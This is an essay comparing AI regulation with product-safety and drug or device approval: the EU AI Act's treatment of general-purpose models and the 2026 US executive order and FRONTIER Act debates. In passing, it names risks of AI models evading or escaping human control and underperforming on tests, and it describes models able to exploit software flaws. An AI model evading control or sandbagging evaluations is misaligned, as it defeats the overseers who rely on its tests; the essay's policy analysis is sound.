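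Licensing wouldn't solve the problem of disclaimers by itself, either. A company that says its chatbot doesn't practise medicine has no reason to apply for a licence. A board would then have to decide whether the chatbot was practising medicine, which is almost the same question as whether it is a medical device. The law generally judges people by their conduct, so someone who diagnoses and treats patients without a licence isn't excused by a disclaimer. A licensing system for AI would need a similar rule, and would face the same difficulty in deciding which chatbots it covers.

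## The EU AI Act and models without an intended purpose

A board that licensed AI the way clinicians are licensed would have to decide which chatbots practise medicine. EU lawmakers faced a broader version of that problem because their AI Act sorted all AI by the purpose its maker gives it. The Act is the only large experiment in extending product-safety law, which covers toys, lifts and medical devices, to AI in general.

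### What the 2021 draft took from product safety

EU product-safety law lets makers sell a product throughout the European market if they show that it meets common requirements. *Doctor Chatbot* (Hauglid and Mahler, 2023) describes the law's two aims, protecting people and letting goods cross borders freely, as equally important. Lawmakers work out in advance how each kind of product could hurt someone. A toy maker, for example, has to consider sharp edges, flammability and poisonous materials. The maker then carries out a conformity assessment, with an outside body if the product is risky enough, and puts the CE mark on it.

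The European Commission's draft of April 2021 applied the same steps to AI. It defined intended purpose almost exactly as EU device law does, with the provider (the company that puts the AI system on the market) in place of the manufacturer. An AI system could count as high-risk for either of two reasons:

- Its purpose appeared on a list in Annex III of the draft, which covered areas such as employment and law enforcement.
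- It was a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and product law already required an outside body to assess that product. Most diagnostic software falls under this rule, because device law requires such an assessment.

The provider of a high-risk system had to manage risks, run a quality management system, check the training data for bias and complete a conformity assessment. After release, the provider had to monitor the system and report serious incidents. A device maker would recognise nearly all of these duties. Providers of most other systems, such as spam filters, had few duties or none.

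Hauglid and Mahler found that even some medical AI could be classified as less risky than it is. A therapy chatbot, for example, might end up in the lowest risk category, although a bad answer to a suicidal user could be fatal.

### Four attempts to fit in general-purpose models

The draft Act had no category for a system whose maker named no purpose. A company that sold access to a language model for any lawful use had not chosen a purpose on the high-risk list, so the high-risk rules did not clearly apply to it.

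Slovenia, which chaired the Council of member states in late 2021, proposed stating in the Act that it would not cover a general-purpose system until a company gave the system a regulated purpose. That company would then become the provider. OpenAI argued similarly in a 2022 paper for EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

France reversed this approach when it took over the Council presidency in 2022, and the Council adopted a version of the French text that December. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, had pressed lawmakers to cover general-purpose systems. Under the Council's text, a system that *could* serve a high-risk purpose would have to meet the high-risk requirements once the Commission had adapted them. A developer could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in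 good faith.

That rule was either too strict or too lenient. Without the exclusion, a developer would have had to manage the risks of every purpose on the list, from exam marking to border control. But the developer could have avoided these duties by adding one sentence to the instructions. In April 2023, the AI Now Institute and more than 50 other experts and organisations argued that a standard disclaimer should not release developers from responsibility.

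ChatGPT had come out a week before the Council's vote, and the European Parliament wrote its own position with chatbots in mind. In June 2023 it proposed duties for every "foundation model", whatever its use. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, control the quality of their data, run a quality management system and register the model. This would have applied much of product-safety regulation to the model itself, without the intended purpose that device makers use to decide what to test.

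In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose AI models and proposed codes of conduct instead. They argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI, not the technology. European developers, including Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied for lighter treatment. Negotiators reached a compromise in December.

### The final design

The 2024 Act keeps the concept of intended purpose for AI systems and adds a separate chapter for general-purpose models. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025) describes the law as regulating systems according to their risks and general-purpose models "according to their capabilities".

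Developers of general-purpose models must document their models, summarise the training data and have a copyright policy. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless they pose systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance because it has a very large number of business users.

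### One model, three uses

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and rents it to three companies. One builds an app that translates menus, another sells software that sorts job applicants, and a third sells hospitals a tool that triages emergency patients. The three companies' duties differ greatly, but the developer has the same duties in all three cases, including those for systemic risk.

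| | Translating menus | Sorting job applicants | Triaging emergency patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Not high-risk | High-risk: a listed purpose | High-risk: a listed purpose and, usually, a medical device |
| Who assesses the system before sale | Nobody | The company that makes the software | An outside body, together with the device assessment |
| What the user must do | Nothing specific | The employer oversees the system and tells applicants about it | The hospital oversees the system and tells patients about it |
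| Start of the high-risk rules | None apply | 2 December 2027 | The same date for the listed purpose; 2 August 2028 for devices |

The menu app shows a weakness of classifying AI systems by purpose. A mistranslated allergy warning could kill a diner, but translation isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, though a bad result there means someone misses out on a job interview.

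A national authority oversees the recruitment company. If the model's developer sold the hiring software itself, the Commission's AI Office would oversee it. That rule doesn't cover AI in regulated products, so national authorities supervise a triage device even if the model's developer makes it.

An employer that pastes job applications into an ordinary chatbot instead of using specialist software gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must then document, assess and monitor that system. Few employers could do this, and many won't know that they are legally required to.

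### What the recruitment company cannot see

Critics of this division say downstream companies have duties they lack the information to meet. The recruitment company must build its system on training data that meet the Act's quality criteria, which include checks for bias, but it has never seen most of the data behind the model it rents.

It can still test the results. Suppose it submits 1,000 applications twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The software shortlists only the man's copy in 50 cases and only the woman's in 20. Men have an advantage of 30 in 1,000, or three percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of

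1.96 × √(70 − 30² ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 points. The company has found a bias without any help from the developer, and it could do so because sorting applicants is a fixed task with an obvious test. But the result doesn't explain where the bias came from, and the developer's next version may behave differently.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 in response to part of this complaint. When a company turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. Companies that supply a model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing on what information and access they will provide. Companies that breach either duty can be fined.

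This rule keeps a narrower version of the disclaimer from the Council's 2022 text. An original provider that has clearly said its system must not become high-risk does not have to give the new provider this help. The employer with the chatbot could therefore have all the duties of a provider but no right to the documents under this rule. The paragraph on written agreements has no exception for disclaimers, so the two provisions are hard to reconcile. That paragraph also covers open-source general-purpose models, whose developers cannot realistically sign an agreement with everyone who downloads a copy.

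### Named risks in place of a purpose

A developer that must reduce systemic risk needs to know which risks to look for, but a general-purpose model has no stated use from which to identify them. The safety chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice instead lists four risks: loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers must also look for other risks of similar scale.

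The European Commission's Code sets out four steps that a developer must complete before putting a model on the market. The developer identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and starts again. It judges acceptability against tiers of risk that it defines in advance. A tier for biological weapons might begin where a model helps a novice through a step that normally takes training, and the developer has to state which safeguards a model at that tier needs. It also has to estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. Device law requires no such forecast, because an X-ray tool still has the same function in its next version.

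Much of the procedure still comes from product safety. The developer is responsible for its product and has to document its processes, name the people in charge, manage risk over the whole lifecycle and monitor the model after release. However, an outside body that assesses a risky medical device can refuse to certify it, whereas a developer under the Code sets its own limits for acceptable risk and decides whether its model is within them, though the AI Office can challenge that judgement.

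The list of four named risks makes the job manageable but leaves everyday harms to others. Bias against women in hiring isn't on the list, so in practice the recruitment company has to find it. This division of labour is sensible if the company gets enough information and access to find such bias.

### The 10²⁵ threshold

A common rule of thumb puts the number of training operations at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of text a model learns from. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

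6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴,

just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens the total is 1.02 × 10²⁵, and the Act presumes systemic risk. The extra text probably makes the model only slightly more capable.

Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, partly because better methods let smaller models match older, larger ones. The threshold also covers only general-purpose models, so a specialised biology model could be dangerous and still fall outside the chapter. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter worry instead that the threshold will cover too many models.

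Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds the same year as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, and a model can't lower the figure by underperforming on a test. But the filter's value depends on the checks that follow it. The Act lets developers contest the presumption and lets the Commission designate smaller models, but the Commission needs enough skilled staff to carry out these checks. The Code's drafters recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit. The Digital Omnibus promises the office "adequate resources", subject to the EU's budget, and leaves the threshold unchanged.

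### The position in late 2026

The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office inspect companies that build AI systems on their own models, and seal their premises and records during an inspection.

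The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed purposes, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for regulated products. The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. Developers of these models can follow the Code instead, but it doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that a standard would.

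Because of the delay, officials are enforcing the new and untested part of the Act before the part that copies decades of product-safety practice has taken effect.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only bought time. The criticism is fair for the main requirements, most of which survive, but the Omnibus cuts some duplication for makers of medical devices. By August 2027 the Commission must specify which of the Act's duties it will limit where product law already protects people at least as well. Device makers can use a single quality management system for the Act and medical device law. The bodies that assess devices can also check the AI requirements, though they must apply for a separate designation by January 2028.

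The Omnibus made a bigger change for machinery, moving it to a second list of products. For products on that list, officials write the AI requirements into the product's own law, and most of the AI Act no longer applies directly. Medical devices stayed on the original list. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that disagreement over these lists delayed the deal.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate reform of the device regulations, which as drafted would move them to the second list as well. Parliament's public health committee largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December 2026. If the move becomes law, device regulators will again set most of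 the rules for medical AI.

### A ban based on what a system foreseeably does

The Omnibus also contains a rule for general-purpose systems that doesn't depend on the maker's stated purpose. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers any system for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards.

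An image generator's provider therefore can't escape the ban by calling its product a tool for artists. A similar argument holds that the FDA should judge a chatbot by the medical questions its maker knows people will ask. This reasoning is easier to apply to an image generator because the harm is specific. A regulator can ask the system for such images, see whether it produces them, and check whether the provider fixes a failure that users report. A regulator can't test as directly for bad medical advice in general, because whether the advice is bad depends on the patient.

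The rule only partly covers open-weight models. It applies when a system can produce the images "without requiring significant technical modification", so a provider isn't automatically responsible for what someone does after retraining a downloaded copy. The person who uses that copy to make the images is still breaking the law.

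## The White House's comparison with FDA drug approval in 2026

The EU's ban on fake intimate images covers a harm that a regulator can test for directly. In May 2026 a senior White House official suggested a much broader rule for the United States, under which developers would have to prove new AI models safe before release, as drug companies must do with new drugs. The administration soon settled for voluntary testing. Weeks later it imposed restrictions that led Anthropic to shut down its newest models, without publishing a standard that the models had failed to meet.

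### From Mythos to the June order

In April, Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected partner companies, because the model could quickly find and exploit flaws in widely used software. That ability raised fears that attackers would gain it too before defenders had fixed the flaws.

On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said in a television interview that the White House was considering an executive order on future models with similar risks. These models would go through a process and reach the public once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). MeriTalk reported that Hassett expected any order to apply first to Mythos.

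The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was the obvious civilian tester and had agreements to evaluate models from five companies. Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* reports that the center had carried out 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. But it had only about 30 staff and had received $30 million since 2024.

Other officials quickly distanced themselves from Hassett's comparison. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly promised support for "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy". David Sacks, who had left the post of AI czar in March but still co-chaired the president's science council, said the real problem was that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months. He wanted the government to strengthen American computer systems instead of constraining American companies.

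*Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the White House invited the heads of the leading laboratories to the order's signing on 21 May, but President Trump called it off that day and said the order "could have been a blocker". Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had each spoken to Trump shortly before. Yet a leaked draft shows that the order was voluntary and already contained a clause against compulsory licensing. Its strongest provision on testing gave the government access to certain models for 90 days before launch.

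Trump signed a new version on 2 June. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes it as nearly identical to the leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that the access period fell from 90 days to 30 and that the commerce secretary was added as a consultant on the process. Some industry officials had pushed for a 14-day period for access.

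### What the order provides for

The signed text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Officials develop a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered.
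3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

This process differs from drug approval in almost every respect. The classified test determines whether a model is covered, not whether it is safe, and the order sets no pass mark for release. Officials don't weigh benefits against harms, and the order gives them no power to block a release. It mainly gives defenders a head start, but doesn't specify how long a developer should wait between giving a model to its partners and releasing it to everyone.

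NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime. The order's wording is narrower, stating that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or clearance before release. It does not remove the government's powers under other laws. Another clause states that the order gives nobody a right enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't use it to challenge a restriction.

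### Approval by negotiation

The gap in the wording soon mattered. After the order, Anthropic widened access to Mythos and to a related model, Claude Fable. The White House responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models. Anthropic said the controls were so hard to enforce that it had to shut the models down. Fable came back weeks later with new guardrails. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

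*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) argues that the United States had acquired an "FDA for AI" in practice. Londoño wrote it for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that also opposes formal approval, and considers the informal version worse than formal approval in some ways. Outsiders did not know what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The government relied on verbal evidence and produced no report from an expert evaluation, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the controls lifted.

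A company that makes chest X-ray software is in a much better position:

| | Maker of X-ray software | Anthropic in summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Federal regulations state what each type of software must show | No public standard |
| Decision | A dated FDA decision, after a median of 134 days for devices cleared by comparison | An unexpected restriction with no announced end date |
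| Reasons | The FDA must explain a refusal | Verbal evidence |
| Appeal | Review by a more senior official, then the courts | Private talks with the White House |

Londoño concludes that developers who refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, but the Fable case doesn't quite show that. Anthropic says it had tested the model with officials, who assured the company that the model was safe. If so, taking part in the tests did not protect Anthropic.

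Some secrecy can be justified, since a detailed account of how to get past Fable's safeguards would help attackers. But officials could publish the standard they apply and a summary of their reasons without revealing the method of attack.

### Objections to an FDA for AI, and the replies

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a response to Hassett, makes most of the main objections. One is that nobody can say what "safe" means for a tool with unlimited uses. This is a good objection to Hassett's wording, but rules can name the harms they cover, as the EU's Code of Practice does. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, covers only risks of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful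 human oversight, or evading control. Even when a rule names the harms, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The objection with the most historical evidence is that requiring approval causes delays. The FDA did not approve the beta blocker propranolol for high blood pressure until 1978, ten years after first approving it in the US. The article cites estimates that delays to such drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Delaying an AI model might slow work in many industries at once, including work on cybersecurity.

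The article also warns that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models are often released and replaced in 10 to 15 months. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the drug figure runs from discovery to registration and includes years of laboratory work and trials. It is fairer to compare a model's time on the market with the length of a review. For a model that would otherwise be on sale for a year, a 30-day wait takes up 8% of that time, a 90-day wait 25%, and the 134-day median for device clearance 37%. Sacks called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because laboratories could take part without delaying releases. Defenders also don't have to wait as long as the public, because the June order arranges early access to powerful tools for them, which the article accepts they should have.

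Approval can also protect large companies from competition by start-ups and university laboratories, which can't afford lawyers and long waits. A law can reduce this problem by making duties depend on a developer's size. The FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A smaller company would still have to publish reports and disclose serious incidents if it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

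The constitutional objection is that AI models produce speech, so requiring permission to release them may be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before anyone has heard it. Londoño adds that officials could use approval to punish companies they dislike. The reply is that a regulator can act on what a model enables people to do, such as break into a hospital's computers, regardless of the opinions it expresses. This reply is weaker for a rule against persuasive or misleading output, because the harm comes from the speech itself.

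In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-censorship law and held that a film-censorship system must put the burden of proof on the censor and lead to a prompt court decision. Anthropic had neither protection under the informal controls on Fable. Courts have not settled how far this case applies to the release of a model.

Opponents also fear that requiring approval would help foreign competitors, who wouldn't have to wait. Trump cited America's lead over China as a reason for dropping the May order. But Sacks's forecast of rival models within six months also supports a short period of testing. If attackers will soon have the ability, defenders need to use the American model to fix flaws before then. The forecast is a much better argument against a long review than a short one, because a rival could catch up during a long review.

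Supporters of binding rules also argue that voluntary measures have already failed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, cited that summer's incidents with AI agents in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. They asked for government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The letter makes a good case that outsiders need more access, but it doesn't include the criteria a model would have to meet to pass.

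### Three proposals for a law

Three proposals followed. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026). In September, Reuters reported on a draft under negotiation in the Senate. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

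| | Evidence required | Who judges it | Who can block a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety policies, reports on new models and yearly audits; for the largest developers, also an assessment at least every six months | Independent auditors; for the largest developers, also verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | The commerce secretary, in an emergency |
| Senate draft | Proof of reasonable precautions, if the commerce secretary asks for it | The commerce secretary, who could send government auditors to test products | The government, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court |
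| Anthropic's draft | Evaluations | Evaluators who need no licence | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk |

The proposals differ most in who has to prove what. Under Hassett's comparison, the developer would have had to prove that its model was safe. The Senate draft comes closest to that, because a developer would have to show that its precautions were reasonable. Under the other two proposals, the government would have to justify stopping a model.

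The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires licensed verifiers to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $20 billion and could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 20, the expected loss is $50 billion and it fails. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree by that much about the probability of an event that has never happened. The bill includes benefits in the decision, as drug approval does, but it doesn't supply the trial data that make the comparison possible for a drug.

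The developer would choose and pay its verifier, which creates a conflict of interest. To limit it, the bill requires verifiers to be independent of the industry and to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. A verifier could lose its licence if it missed a serious weakness. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so they would have less to lose from a careless assessment.

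The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and would get a decision within 30 days of applying. For a final order, the secretary would have to make written findings and publish the order with sensitive details removed. It would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on new findings. Courts could review final orders, but they could review provisional ones only on constitutional grounds, so a company might wait more than six weeks to bring an ordinary court challenge.

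This would give developers much of what Anthropic lacked in the summer. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could try to avoid this limit by giving another reason, such as keeping technology from foreign nationals. The developer would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

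The Senate draft is harder to assess because the negotiators had published no text (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would create a "duty of care" to prevent catastrophic risks, but Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable precautions (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). Senators also differed over testing. Amy Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell wanted the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*).

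Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Requiring the government to go to court first would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but it could delay action in an emergency. All three proposals would override some state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists California's Senate Bill 53 among those the FRONTIER Act would override. Anthropic said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

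None of these proposals had become law by early December. The House had referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The Senate talks had stalled by late September, and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Trump had also suggested that existing powers were enough, so he might not sign a bill even if Congress passed one.

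Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes AI bills that were still in committee as members prepared for the new Congress in January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

### One verdict on a product that changes

Hassett's comparison assumes one decision about one finished product, which suits a drug better than software. The debate included hardly any discussion of how device regulators handle software that changes. Opponents of an FDA for AI also mostly used drugs as examples. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* does mention delays to COVID tests and home genetic tests, which the FDA regulates as devices, so the device system can also be slow. But it doesn't discuss how that system handles updates.

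The June order has the same gap. Sacks said that it should apply to a major jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not to a small update such as the one from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8. But the order covers any model above the NSA's threshold and makes no exception for small updates, so a minor update to a covered model could be covered too. If officials follow Sacks's reading, a developer could avoid new tests by making many small improvements, because the order doesn't require comparing each update with the original version, as a change control plan does.

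The Fable case shows why rules for updates matter. After Anthropic shut the model down, it returned with different guardrails. No public document states which tests the new version had to pass, or whether Anthropic could later loosen a guardrail that blocked too many harmless requests. For a medical device, an approved change control plan would settle both points.

The FRONTIER Act is closer to device regulation than Hassett's comparison was. Besides the regular assessments, a verifier would have to report within seven days if a new ability or a change to the model invalidated its earlier conclusions. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, including any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. An emergency order would normally also cover fine-tuned copies of the model.

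The bill is much vaguer about which changes need a new assessment. Its definition of a "substantial modification" is circular, because it covers any significant change in how a developer deploys a model if the change makes a risk assessment necessary. Its examples are new features, new fine-tuning options, and publication of the weights. They don't include further training by the developer, which could make a model more dangerous without changing how people access it. The developer must also state the model's intended use in its public report, but unlike the intended use of a device, this doesn't limit which changes the developer can make.

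The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write clearer criteria, and could borrow from the FDA's guidance on change control plans.
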